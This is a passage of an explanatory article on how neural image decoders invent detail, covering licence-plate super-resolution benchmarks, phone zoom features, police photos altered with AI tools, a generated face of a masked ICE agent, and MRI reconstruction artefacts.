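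This gave 1,380 views. Participants rated a pair only if they noticed a difference, which left 1,131 ratings. They noticed a difference in 89% of views, not counting those of the identical pair.

| Question about the difference | Effect of a miscompression on the six-point scale | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could it cause a misunderstanding? | +0.98 | 0.86 |
| Did deliberate editing cause it? | +0.99 | 0.78 |
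| Did uncontrolled distortion cause it? | −0.71 | 0.64 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the average shift in ratings divided by the spread that remains after accounting for differences between people and between scenes. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.86 would mean the average miscompressed copy seemed riskier than about 80% of the other copies. Hofer and Böhme classify this effect as large and the other two as moderate.

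The researchers conclude that people often mistake miscompressions for deliberate edits. Viewers did rate miscompressed copies as more likely to have been edited than other copies, but it is less clear that most viewers believed they had been. Of the 18 miscompressed copies, nine had an average rating on the "likely" side for editing. Only four were rated higher on average for editing than for distortion. These showed a bag that had changed colour, a man whose face and hand had lost their features, missing jewellery and an altered tattoo.

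For the altered digit on the camera, the average rating was 2.7 out of 6 for editing and 4.6 for distortion, so most viewers probably did not suspect tampering. Everyone saw this pair first, which may have affected the answers.

A copy could look edited to participants even when its meaning had not changed. A neural copy that had only smoothed the picture received one of the highest ratings for editing, 4.7, perhaps because the smoothing resembled a beauty filter. Two thirds of the participants had never heard of neural compression, so many had no reason to consider it as a cause.

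The miscompressed neural copies took between 0.08 and 0.47 bpp and every JPEG took more than that, so the comparison was not made at equal file sizes. The study therefore shows only how people react to JPEGs of ordinary quality. Damage would have been much easier to see in JPEGs as small as the neural copies.

Participants had the original, which people who receive a picture normally lack, and they knew from the instructions that the two pictures differed. Even so, about one in seven noticed no difference in the Paris scene, where HiFiC had removed the people on the grass and turned a crowd on some steps into a dark blur.

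## Can a network recover an unreadable licence plate?

Licence plates suit a learned prior unusually well, because one country's plates share a few typefaces and a fixed layout. An older Brazilian plate has three letters followed by four digits, and the newer Mercosur layout has three letters, a digit, a letter and two digits. Seven characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits allow about 78 billion combinations, but only 176 million of them fit the older layout. A network that has learned this layout can rule out more than 99.7% of the combinations before it receives a picture.

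But the remaining 176 million are all valid plates, and the layout gives no reason to prefer one to another. In a blurred word, the clear letters help identify the unclear one, so "h?use" is probably "house", whereas the letters ABC on a plate give no hint of the digits that follow. The layout supplies 9 of the 36 or so bits in a plate number, so the picture has to supply the other 27. If the picture doesn't distinguish an 8 from a 3, a network can still draw either one sharply, in the right typeface and place.

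### A benchmark with real pictures

Researchers usually tested plate upscalers on good photographs that they had shrunk and damaged themselves. For *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025), Nascimento, Lima and colleagues instead collected real images of the same plates from far away and close up. They filmed a road beside the Federal University of Paraná, in Brazil, during the day for six months. From each of 10,000 passes they kept the five frames in which the vehicle was farthest away and the five in which it was nearest. They ran text-recognition software on the near frames and checked the output by hand to get the true text for the far ones.

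Half the recordings were 1280×960 pixels and half were 1920×1080. The distant plates had a median width of 35 pixels in the first group and 49 in the second, so a character in the first group was at most about five pixels wide. The researchers used five upscalers to double the width and height of these distant-plate images, then passed the results to GP_LPR, a plate-recognition program. No plate in the test set of 4,005 passes appeared in the training set.

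| Picture given to GP_LPR | All 7 characters right, one frame | All 7 right, vote over five frames | At least 5 right, one frame | At least 5 right, vote over five frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distant plate, no upscaling | 2.2% | – | 20.1% | – |
| SR3 (general-purpose, diffusion) | 18.4% | 28.3% | 68.3% | 81.5% |
| LPSRGAN (for plates) | 19.6% | 28.8% | 67.4% | 76.9% |
| Real-ESRGAN (general-purpose, adversarial) | 20.2% | 29.5% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
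| PLNET (for plates) | 29.9% | 40.9% | 76.9% | 85.8% |
| LCDNet (for plates) | 29.9% | 42.3% | 77.1% | 86.9% |
| Near plate, no upscaling | 85.2% | – | 99.8% | – |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the main results: 1.7%, 31.1% and 44.7% instead of 2.2%, 29.9% and 42.3%.)

The best upscalers made a large difference, but about 70% of the plates they enlarged still had at least one wrong character. In the published examples, a W became a K, a B became an R or an H, and a Q became an O. Resolution mattered more than the choice of upscaler. With LCDNet and five frames, GP_LPR read 61.4% of plates from the larger recordings and 23.5% from the smaller ones. Artificially damaged images had also made the task look easier than it is, with LPSRGAN reaching 93.9% on a synthetic test set.

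These figures count wrong readings, which are not always caused by invented characters. GP_LPR misread 14.8% of the near plates, which no upscaler had processed, so some of the errors come from GP_LPR itself.

An upscaler's only information about a particular plate comes from the small picture, so any evidence of the plate's number in the enlargement was already in the small picture. The upscaler can only make that evidence easier for the recognition program to use. The 2.2% therefore shows how badly one program reads tiny pictures, and the pictures may contain much more information about the number than that figure suggests.

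A larger competition the following year supports this. Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition*, gave teams 20,000 passes for training and 3,000 for testing, with five distant frames of each test plate. Some recordings were made in rain or at night. Of the 99 teams that submitted final entries, the winner read 82.13% of the plates completely, and the average team read 61.3%. The winning team trained an upscaler and a recognition program together. The third-placed team trained its recognition programs directly on small pictures, without an upscaler, and still read 80.17%.

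The winner's score cannot be compared directly with the earlier 42.3%, because all the competition's recordings had the higher resolution and the teams had far more training data. The training and test pictures also came from the same camera, whereas investigators rarely have thousands of labelled plates from the camera that filmed a crime.

### A claim of no hallucination

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2019) wrote in an early paper, *Practical License Plate Recognition in Unconstrained Surveillance Systems with Adversarial Super-Resolution*, that their upscaler could capture tiny plates "without hallucination". Their evidence was a handful of enlarged examples and improved recognition accuracy, which rose on their own dataset from 84.16% with a standard recognition program to 93.83% with their full system.

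That is a real improvement, but it leaves an error rate of about 6%, and the researchers did not count how many of the errors were clean but false characters. The pictures were also fairly easy. A program could read 84% of them without an upscaler, so most still contained the evidence it needed, and the prior seldom had to supply a missing character. The dataset had 1,800 samples but only 50 different plates, so a network could do well by memorising them if the same plates appeared in training and testing. The results show that the system helped with small plates, but they do not rule out invented detail.

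Nascimento, Laroca and colleagues (2023) worked with harder pictures and reported the opposite. In *Super-Resolution of License Plate Images Using Attention Modules and Sub-Pixel Convolution Layers*, they described an upscaler, PLNET, that tended to "hallucinate" when uncertain, drawing whichever character best fitted the small picture. It turned a 3 into a J and a Z into a 2. They suggested that the network should also learn which positions on a plate hold letters and which hold digits.

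### Punishing confusion between letters and digits

Nascimento, Laroca and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing License Plate Super-Resolution*, built this idea into the loss function of LCDNet. During training, a recognition program reads each enlarged plate, and the loss compares its answer with the true text. In simplified notation, the loss is

−(1/7)·Σ wₖ·log pₖ + β·m + (1 − SSIM)/2

pₖ is the probability that the recognition program gives to the correct character in position k, and m is the number of positions where it reads a letter instead of a digit or the reverse. SSIM, the single-scale form of MS-SSIM, compares the enlarged plate with the good photograph and is 1 when they are identical. The weights wₖ start neutral. After each pass through the training data, the training program raises the weights of the characters most often confused.

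Suppose the true character is an 8 and the recognition program gives it a probability of 0.5. That position adds 0.69 to the sum, or 1.39 if the weight has doubled. The layout penalty β is also added if the program reads the character as a B, but not if it reads it as a 3, because 3 is also a digit.

On artificially damaged plates, this version of LCDNet led to complete readings 49.8% of the time, compared with 45.9% when Nascimento and colleagues kept the rest of the design but used their older loss. On a small set of real pairs, it reached 39.5%, about three percentage points more than PLNET.

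Higher weights push the network to use small differences between similar characters, but they can't help when the picture contains no difference. In the earlier example, a smudge was a 6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise an 8. If both digits have weight w and the recognition program gives the 6 a probability of p, the expected loss is

−w·[0.6·log p + 0.4·log(1 − p)]

which is lowest at p = 0.6 whatever the value of w. A higher weight makes the mistake more expensive without changing the best guess.

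The layout penalty is different because it adds real information. Suppose that, judged by shape alone, a smudge is a B with probability 0.5, an 8 with 0.3 and a 3 with 0.2. If the plate's layout allows only a digit in that position, the B is impossible, and the probabilities become 0.6 for the 8 and 0.4 for the 3. A program that chooses the most likely character would always be wrong here without the layout rule, but is right 60% of the time with it.

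But the remaining errors are harder to notice, because a false 8 in a digit's place still makes a valid plate, whereas an investigator would recognise a B there as a mistake. In one published example, a spot of light fell on a character, and PLNET and SR3 both drew a J, while LCDNet drew something closer to a 3. The plate's layout can explain why LCDNet drew a digit, but the evidence for which digit had to come from what remained visible.

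The rule also depends on knowing which layout applies. The two Brazilian layouts differ only in the fifth character, which is a digit on older plates and a letter on Mercosur plates, so if the layout is unknown, an unclear fifth character could be either an 8 or a B. The fifth-placed team in the 2026 competition had its program try both layouts in uncertain cases and keep the better-scoring result.

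### Seven characters and five frames

A program that reads most characters correctly can still misread most plates. If it has a 90% chance of reading each of seven characters correctly and the errors are independent, it will get all seven right on 0.9⁷, or 48%, of plates. It will get at least five right on 97% of plates. To read 95% of plates without error, it would need an accuracy of 99.3% per character.

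In the 2025 benchmark, errors tended to fall on the same plates. LCDNet read every character correctly on 29.9% of plates. If errors were independent, that would imply 84% accuracy per character and at least five correct characters on about 92% of plates, but only 77.1% reached that mark. Picture quality varied from plate to plate, and pictures that were poor from end to end produced several errors each.

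Video provides several frames of the same plate, and Nascimento and colleagues compared three ways of combining the readings from five frames. With LCDNet, keeping the reading with the highest confidence recovered 35.7% of plates in full, taking the most frequent complete reading recovered 40.7%, and voting on each position separately recovered 42.3%. Voting by position can correct different mistakes in different frames. If three frames end in 173, 128 and 623, the vote gives 123, even though no frame produced that number.

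The benefit of combining frames depends on the errors being independent from frame to frame. If they are, a character that is read correctly 90% of the time in one frame is read correctly in most of five frames 99.1% of the time, and the chance of getting a whole seven-character plate right rises from 48% to 94%. If every frame repeats the same errors, that chance stays at 48%, and five matching readings are no better evidence than one.

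Voting across frames can make the result less accurate. If a network picks the right character in only 40% of frames, a majority vote over five independent frames with two candidate characters will be right 32% of the time. If the network always turns a certain blurred W into a K, the vote for K will be unanimous.

The benchmark's figures show that errors in different frames were far from independent. If they had been independent, a five-frame vote starting from 84% accuracy per character would have read about 80% of plates correctly, nearly twice the 42.3% that LCDNet achieved. The shared prior may be one reason, but some plates were probably dirty or badly lit in every frame, and the added frames showed the vehicle from slightly farther away than the first. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it means that agreement between frames deserves much less trust than the simple calculation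 suggests.

### Ranked readings instead of a picture

Forensic researchers have also built programs that list the possible characters instead of producing an enlarged picture. The network in Lorch, Agarwal and Farid's *Forensic Reconstruction of Severely Degraded License Plates* (2019) gives a probability for each of 37 symbols (26 letters, 10 digits and a blank for shorter plates) in each of seven positions.

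The network was tested on 1,000 photographs of real American plates that had been shrunk and made noisy. At a width of 25 pixels and a moderate noise level, its first choice was right for 72.9% of characters. People had identified 33.3% in an earlier, similar test. A plate that people cannot read may therefore still contain usable evidence. The network's most common mistakes were plausible, such as reading an O as a 0, a B or a D.

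The network's top five choices included the correct character for 93.3% of positions. If errors were independent, its first choices would give a correct plate only 11% of the time, while the top-five lists would include every correct character 62% of the time. Those lists allow 78,125 combinations, which is too many to identify a car but few enough to search for in a vehicle register. An upscaled picture normally shows only one character in each position and leaves out the other four.

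A program can also use information about how the picture was damaged. In *Forensic License Plate Recognition with Compression-Informed Transformers*, Moussa, Maier and colleagues (2022) gave their network the JPEG quality setting along with the picture. On synthetic German plates only 20 pixels wide, the network read 14.43% of the plates in full, compared with 5.53% for the best earlier method. Part of the gain came from a better network, and the quality setting helped most with the worst pictures.

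Results on synthetic plates may not carry over to real video. Maier, Moussa and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Scoring for the Recognition of Degraded License Plates*, trained a network on synthetic German plates, and it read about 75% of new synthetic plates completely. They then filmed 95 passing cars with a smartphone, after covering each real plate with a printed one. Reading single frames, the network got 37.4% of characters right. Averaging its answers over all the frames of a car raised this to 54.2%, and giving more weight to the frames with clearer answers raised it to 62.7%. The weight for each frame was

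1 − H/H_max

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and H_max is its largest possible value. A frame that gives every symbol the same probability gets a weight of 0, and one that gives a single symbol all the probability gets 1.

Even with this weighting, the network's first choice was the correct plate for only 5 of the 95 cars. Its top five choices included the correct plate for 35.

A ranked list is most useful if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that readings given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Neural networks are often too confident about pictures unlike those in their training set. Schirrmacher, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tried to detect such overconfidence in *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition*. They obtained five slightly different predictions for each picture, for example from five separately trained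 networks, and treated disagreement between them as a warning of error.

On lightly damaged synthetic plates, the warning scored up to about 0.96, where random guessing gives roughly 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On strongly damaged plates, which investigators can't check by eye, the scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.72. With some kinds of damage, the wrong characters typically showed less disagreement than the right ones.

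According to Maier and colleagues, one reason disagreement between predictions can mislead is that, when a picture contains almost no evidence, every prediction may spread its probability evenly over all the symbols. The predictions then agree, although none of them gives any character a higher probability than the rest. Maier and colleagues' reliability score also accounts for how evenly the probability is spread and how far apart the leading candidates are. They report that it removed most of the false readings and kept most of the correct ones.

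Schirrmacher and colleagues also found a safer use for upscaling. They trained a network to enlarge plates and read them at the same time, with the two tasks sharing only the first layer. This usually improved both the readings and the detection of errors, and raised the best score on strongly damaged plates to 0.775. The reading part never receives the enlarged picture, so a false character in that picture cannot affect the reading.

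Most teams in the 2026 competition concentrated on accuracy, which decided the ranking. The winner's average confidence was only 6.67 percentage points higher for correct readings than for wrong ones, so confidence alone may not help much in finding its 536 errors among 3,000 plates. The sixth-placed team read slightly fewer plates correctly (79.5%) but had a gap of 20.47 points. Laroca and colleagues treat a larger gap as a sign of better calibration, but a program that was right 82% of the time and gave every reading a confidence of 82% would be well calibrated on average and have no gap.

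### A lead or an identification

The argument for using upscaled plates in investigations is that a partly correct reading can still narrow the search. With LCDNet and a vote across five frames, at least five of the seven characters were right for 86.9% of vehicles. An investigator with a reading of an older Brazilian plate from this method might assume that at most two characters are wrong, without knowing which. Only 5,173 of the 176 million valid plates fit that assumption. If one vehicle in a hundred matches the make and colour in the video, at most about 50 candidates remain, since not every valid plate is in use. The true vehicle would be missing from this list in about 13% of cases.

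Naming one vehicle is much riskier, because the single best reading in the same test was wrong for 57.7% of vehicles, and a false reading may be someone else's number. Maier and colleagues, who include a researcher at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, describe a reconstructed plate as a clue for an analyst, not as evidence in court. Similarly, Amped Software's *DeepPlate* (2024) announced an online service for reading severely degraded plates "for investigative purposes only".

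These positions are compatible if investigators confirm a reading with separate evidence, but how much a match proves depends on how they found it. Suppose they look up only the best reading, and the registered vehicle has the right make and colour. If false readings point to vehicles at random, a false one would match by chance 1% of the time. With the benchmark's 42.3% accuracy, the probability that they have the right vehicle is then

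0.423 / (0.423 + 0.577 × 0.01) = 99%

If investigators instead search all 5,173 nearby plates for a matching car, they should expect dozens of matches by chance, so a match proves little. Checking only the best reading is also less reliable when the network is less accurate on that kind of video. Maier and colleagues found that 5 of 95 plates were read correctly on unfamiliar recordings. At that accuracy, a match on the best reading would be correct only about 85% of the time, so roughly one identification in seven would be wrong.

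## Where has invented detail appeared in phones, police photographs and hospital scans?

The researchers who tested licence-plate upscalers knew the right answers in advance. Similar decoders now run in phones and hospital scanners, and anyone can ask a chatbot to alter a photograph. Outside benchmarks, people have mostly found errors because they knew the subject well or because someone arranged a test.

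Enhancement and editing are different tasks, though news reports tend to call both "AI enhancement". Enhancement software should show the same scene more clearly, so any detail it invents is an error. Editing software changes the picture as instructed, so a change is an error only if nobody requested it. If a user asks for something the camera could not capture, such as the face behind a mask, that part of the result is a guess.

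| Case | What the user wanted | Task | What the original showed of the altered part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung Moon test, 2023 | A zoomed photograph | Enhancement | A blurred disc without craters |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro, 2025 | A zoomed photograph | Enhancement | A few pixels per letter |
| Auckland police, 2026 | Better focus | Enhancement | A blurred bass guitar |
| Westbrook police, 2025 | An added police badge | Editing | Packaging with English text |
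| Vancouver police, 2026 | Names removed | Editing | Ordinary banknotes |
| Minneapolis, 2026 | A mask removed | Generation | Only the mask |

### Craters on a blurred Moon

Samsung has advertised the long zoom on its most expensive Galaxy phones with sharp pictures of the Moon. In March 2023 the Reddit user ibreakphotos tested where the sharpness came from. The user downloaded a good photograph of the Moon, shrank it to 170×170 pixels and blurred it until the craters disappeared. They displayed the blurred image on a monitor, turned off the lights and photographed the screen from across the room with a Galaxy phone. The phone's picture had craters and other fine markings that were not on the screen.

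Samsung explained its method a few days later. When the camera software recognises the Moon, the phone takes and combines more than ten frames, and a neural network then removes noise and enhances the detail. Samsung said the phone does not lay another image over the photograph and users can switch the feature off.

Combining frames helps with the real Moon. Averaging ten frames reduces random noise to about a third, and small hand movements shift the picture by fractions of a pixel, which can add some genuine detail. But every frame of the monitor showed the same blur, so combining them could not reveal craters. The Reddit user also tried a version in which the brightest areas were plain white, with no pattern left to sharpen, and the phone added markings there too. When the user put two blurred Moons side by side, the phone sharpened only one, whereas better optics or more frames would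 have improved both.

Samsung's denial may still be accurate, because a network trained on many pictures of the Moon can encode the Moon's appearance in its weights and produce craters without pasting in a stored photograph. HiFiC similarly produced a 5 in a telephone number that contained no 5.

The Moon suits a learned prior even better than licence plates do, because it always turns nearly the same side towards the Earth. In a photograph of the real Moon, most of the added craters will therefore match real ones. The camera did not record them, but they are in the scene, so they are not invented detail in the sense used here. The phone can add false detail when the Moon looks different from usual. In a further test, the user placed a plain grey square on the blurred Moon, and the phone gave the square a lunar texture. An object passing in front of the real Moon might be altered in the same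 way. Samsung said it would work on distinguishing the real Moon from pictures of it, which would stop the phone from adding craters to photographs of a monitor but would not affect photographs of the sky.

### Generative zoom on the Pixel 10 Pro

Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which came out in August 2025, applies a generative diffusion model to ordinary scenes. The feature, Pro Res Zoom, works at magnifications from 30× to 100× and runs on the phone after the user takes the picture.

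The phone's telephoto camera has 48 million pixels and an optical magnification of 5×. To reach 100×, the phone crops the picture to a twentieth of its width and height, which leaves about 400×300 pixels. To make a finished picture of 12 million pixels, the model has to produce 100 pixels for every one that the camera recorded, compared with nine at 30×. A letter one eightieth as wide as a 100× picture is five recorded pixels wide, about the same as a character on the smaller distant plates in the Brazilian benchmark.

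Google says the phone does not apply the generative model to people it detects, which avoids the most obvious danger, a sharp picture of the wrong face. The phone also saves a version without the generative step, so the owner can compare the two. It marks the generated version as edited with AI in its Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Someone who receives only the generated picture can't compare them, and the record helps only if it is still attached and the recipient looks at it.

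The exclusion does not cover writing. Reviewers who pointed the phone at distant signs found that brickwork, windows and similar textures often looked convincing, but small lettering could turn into sharp marks that were not letters in any alphabet. The phone might also replace one letter with another, and a reviewer might not notice without walking up to the sign. The reviews describe only individual examples, so neither error rate can be estimated from them.

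### A bass guitar with the wrong logo

On 16 September 2026 police in Auckland posted a photograph of a recovered bass guitar on one of their official Facebook pages. It showed an officer and three music shop workers with the instrument, which had been stolen more than three years earlier. According to the post, the bass was a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the one in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Commenters valued such a bass at about $600.

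The shop's manager told the broadcaster RNZ that the instrument really was a Fender. Police had told him that someone used AI to improve the original photo because the bass looked "too blurry". Police confirmed that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus of the photo", called this a breach of police processes, and deleted the post after RNZ sent questions. The fullest account is News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article based on RNZ's reporting. The Otago Daily Times also reported the admission in *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook*.

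This police case fits the theory most closely. Squier sells basses in the same designs as Fender, so a blurred headstock could plausibly carry either name. The software drew a real logo in the right place on the right sort of instrument. Squiers may be more common in the photographs that such software learns from, but police have not named the tool, so outsiders can't check this.

Commenters noticed the error only because the caption contradicted the picture and some of them knew what the two brands cost. If the post had not given a make or price, readers would probably have believed the false logo. The error did not affect the recovery, because officers had identified the bass months earlier by its serial number, in an advertisement on the auction site Trade Me. It is unclear whether the software changed anything besides the logo. RNZ asked for the unaltered photograph and asked how much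 of it the software had changed. If the tool redrew the whole picture, it may also have altered the four people's faces.

New Zealand Police already had a published policy on the acceptable use of generative AI, which covers tools the force has approved. Under the policy, as News Wire quotes it, staff should label output as AI-generated and name the tool unless there is a clear operational reason not to. A label would have given readers a reason to distrust the logo, but only if they knew that a tool for improving focus can change a logo.

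Pennington (2026), in *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology*, reported in October on official documents showing that police had broken their own safeguards several times in 2024 and 2025 while using generative AI in investigations. The benefit there was fast translation of phone and online messages, not better pictures. Police shut down a trial of Whisper, a transcription program, in March 2025 because of misuse, and restarted it that September. According to News Wire, they acknowledged that the shutdown had made staff more likely to use unapproved tools.

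### Edits that changed more than the user asked

In late June 2025 the police department of Westbrook, Maine, posted a photograph of drugs and equipment seized from a house. An officer had asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to the photograph, as reported in The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). The program added the badge but also garbled the text on the packaging and obscured or removed some of the objects.

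Hundreds of people commented on Facebook that the picture looked wrong. The department's leaders saw the garbled text but, according to Police1, assumed it was really on the packaging, as it is on many drug-related items. They had no reason to think that adding a badge could affect anything else in the picture. They found the mistake only when the officer produced the original, in which the text was in ordinary English. The department then stopped using AI for its social media posts.

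Police in Vancouver made a similar mistake a year later. On 24 June 2026 they posted a picture of cash and drugs from a series of arrests around a busy transit station. Steacy (2026), in *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash*, reported that $50 notes in the picture appeared to be labelled "20". The picture was marked "made with AI" on X but not on Facebook. A police spokesman said that staff had used software to remove the names of the accused. The department deleted the picture and posted the original, cropped to exclude the names. It did not answer when asked whether it had a policy on using AI in public communications.

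The cameras had captured the notes and the packaging well enough, and neither case involved upscaling. Many image generators edit a photograph by converting the whole picture into a compact internal description, then generating a new picture from that description and the user's instruction. Small text far from the requested change can therefore come out differently. The Xerox scanner similarly replaced a digit that was legible in its memory. Cropping, or covering a name with a black box, cannot cause this because it leaves the remaining pixels unchanged.

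Saleem (2026), in *Vancouver Police Just Swapped Their AI-Edited Drug Bust Photos For New Ones*, described continuing doubts about the replacement photograph and quoted a user on X who asked whether police were now claiming that this was the real one. That is only one person's reaction, but it suggests a harm that error rates do not measure. After an organisation publishes an altered photograph as a record of an event, some viewers will also distrust the genuine one.

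### A face behind a mask

On 7 January 2026 a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the agent wore a mask throughout. Within hours, pictures that seemed to show him without it were spreading online. Users of X had uploaded frames from the video and asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to remove the mask, and it had filled in the hidden part of his face.

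The mask left less information about the face than a small or blurred picture does. PULSE, the program that turned a pixelated Barack Obama into a white man, at least had to produce a face that matched the input when shrunk. Here the camera had recorded nothing of the man's mouth, chin or cheeks, and many lower faces would fit the same eyes and forehead. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions in circulation, including one in which the man was smiling. Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind the ranked licence-plate readings described earlier, told NPR that AI enhancement "has a tendency to hallucinate facial details". He explained that the result may be clear but still useless for identifying anyone.

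A name soon spread with the picture. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported that at least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of online anger. One, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, told PolitiFact he had never been to Minnesota. Hostile comments flooded his Facebook page, and Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which said it suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign.

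The generated face may have led people to the gun shop owner, because Tuquero notes that he resembles it, but neither report could establish where the name came from. Someone may have searched for a man who looked like the picture, or may have started with the name for some other reason and then found it credible because of the picture. The publisher was probably targeted only because he shared the name. The picture and the false accusations certainly circulated together, but the evidence does not show that one caused the other.

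News organisations, including the Star Tribune and NPR, soon identified the agent as a different man without relying on the generated face. Officials had mentioned that a car had dragged the agent during an earlier operation, and the details matched a court filing that named him.

### How a fast MRI scan fills in what it skipped

Hospitals reconstruct pictures from incomplete data to save time. An MRI scanner uses magnetic fields and radio waves to measure how strongly a slice of the body matches each of many wave patterns, from broad to fine. The table of these measurements is called k-space. When the table is complete, a standard formula, the inverse Fourier transform, turns it into a picture. The scanner usually fills the table one line at a time, so recording only a quarter of the lines can cut the scan to about a quarter of its length.

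A row of four pixels, with brightness a, b, c and d, is enough to show what goes missing. Two of its four measurements are

F₀ = a + b + c + d

F₂ = a − b + c − d

If the scanner skips the other two measurements, adding and subtracting the two it takes gives a + c and b + d, but not the four separate values. A bright spot at a therefore can't be told apart from an equally bright spot at c. In a real scan that skips every second line, the picture appears folded over itself, with one half on top of the other.

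Scanners reduce this ambiguity by using several receiver coils, each of which picks up nearby tissue more strongly. Suppose one coil measures a + c = 100, and another, which receives only half the signal from c, measures a + 0.5c = 80. Then c must be 40 and a 60. But separating the pixels this way amplifies noise. If the second coil reads 81 instead of 80, c comes out as 38, so an error of 1 becomes an error of 2. The more alike the coils are, the larger this error gets. If the second coil received 90% of the signal from c, a misreading of 1 would change c by 10. Skipping more lines makes a scan faster, but it also folds more pixels together and makes them harder to separate, so fast scans are noisy.

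Trained networks then remove noise and estimate what the skipped lines would have contained, using what they have learned from complete scans about how tissue normally looks. Many alternate between prior updates and data updates, like the diffusion decoders described earlier. Siemens Healthineers, which makes MRI scanners, sells a family of such programs called Deep Resolve. Deep Resolve Boost reduces the noise that high acceleration causes. Deep Resolve Sharp increases the sharpness and resolution of the picture, which is the same kind of task as upscaling a photograph.

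### False vessels in the 2020 fastMRI challenge

Some of the first well-documented cases of invented detail in MRI came from a public competition. The fastMRI project, run by NYU Langone Health and Facebook's AI researchers, released raw data from thousands of knee and brain scans and invited teams to reconstruct pictures from a fraction of the measurements. The organisers kept the complete data for the test scans, so they could compare each entry with a picture made from all the measurements.

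The 2020 challenge used brain scans, with about a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements. Eight groups sent in 19 entries. Muckley and colleagues reported in 2021 that several of them contained invented features. An entry that worked from a quarter of the measurements contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal nearby. One that worked from an eighth added a bright line that looked like a gap filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and it blurred the edge of a tumour-like mass. Another added a feature that could be mistaken for a vessel or a fold in the brain's surface. Iagaru and colleagues point out that even some of the highest-ranked entries had such errors.

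These were research networks from 2020, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how often current hospital software makes similar ones. But they show that errors can look like normal anatomy, and a radiologist who saw only the reconstruction would have had no particular reason to question an extra vessel.

Missing features are just as important, and Iagaru and colleagues studied them using the fastMRI brain data. They simulated a scan with an eighth of the measurements and reconstructed it with a U-Net, a common type of image network. They then altered some of the original scans in ways that barely changed the measurements. In different scans they added blood vessels, removed some, and pasted in a pineal cyst, a small fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain. The altered scans looked realistic, but the network produced nearly the same reconstructions as before, with no sign of the pasted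 detail. If a patient had really had that cyst, the reconstructed scan would not have shown it.

A mass, a larger abnormality, was harder to hide because too much of it showed up in the measurements. The part that did not show up looked quite different from the original mass, and the researchers were unsure whether the resulting picture was still realistic.

The researchers constructed all of these ambiguous pairs themselves. They also searched more than 16,500 real brain slices for two different slices whose measurements were close enough for the difference to pass for noise, and found none. Their simulation used a single coil, which provides less information than several coils. The cyst therefore shows what an eightfold acceleration can lose, but the failed search suggests that natural examples may be uncommon, at least in that collection.

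### Deep Resolve Boost in the clinic

Hakim and colleagues evaluated Deep Resolve Boost in neuroradiology, which covers scans of the brain, spine and nearby structures. They compared accelerated scans, reconstructed with Boost, against standard acquisitions. The comparison was by sequence, meaning a set of images that the scanner takes with particular settings to bring out one property of the tissue. Iagaru and colleagues quote the main results:

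| Finding for accelerated scans with Boost | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Good or fair image quality | 94.5% of cases |
| Quality better than the standard scan, or unchanged | 95.7% of sequences |
| Artefacts more pronounced | 27.3% of sequences |
| New artefacts | 84.8% of sequences |

A sequence can have acceptable quality and still contain a new artefact, because the quality rating describes the whole picture and an artefact may occupy only a small part of it. If all the percentages referred to the same set of sequences, at least 79% of them would have had both. Boost removes noise everywhere, so the general impression improves even when one area contains an artefact. The new artefacts commonly affected the brainstem and the deep grey matter. The accelerated scans also showed the boundaries of the hippocampus, the brainstem and the cerebellum less clearly.

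In two patients, the false detail resembled disease. Both had FLAIR scans, which darken fluid so that damaged tissue stands out. The accelerated versions had less noise and looked slightly better overall than the standard ones, but they showed changes in the temporal lobes that a radiologist might have mistaken for an abnormality. Other scans from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions there.

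Iagaru and colleagues cite the evaluation as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, but the figure of 84.8% doesn't quite establish that. It counts artefacts, which can include streaks, ripples and other flaws that no radiologist would mistake for anatomy, and the quoted results do not give the share that looked like something real. The standard scan is also an imperfect reference. The scanner records the two versions at different moments, so a patient who moves during one of them can produce an artefact that the network did not cause. The temporal-lobe changes are better evidence of invented detail than the percentage, because the researchers checked them against other images of the same tissue.

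A smaller study of the same product family had more favourable results. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) covers 26 patients who had both conventional and Deep Resolve scans at one hospital, giving 113 pairs of sequences. Four neuroradiologists rated image quality on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced each image. The Deep Resolve scans took half as long as the conventional ones and preserved image quality.

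Blinding the readers stopped their opinion of the technology from affecting the ratings, but the study was not well placed to find the errors that Hakim and colleagues described. Only 28 of the 113 pairs showed the brain, and only five were FLAIR scans. If one FLAIR scan in ten contained false changes, a sample of five would contain none 59% of the time. Readers rating quality may also give a high score to a clean picture with a small false lesion. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither measured how often a false detail would have changed a diagnosis.

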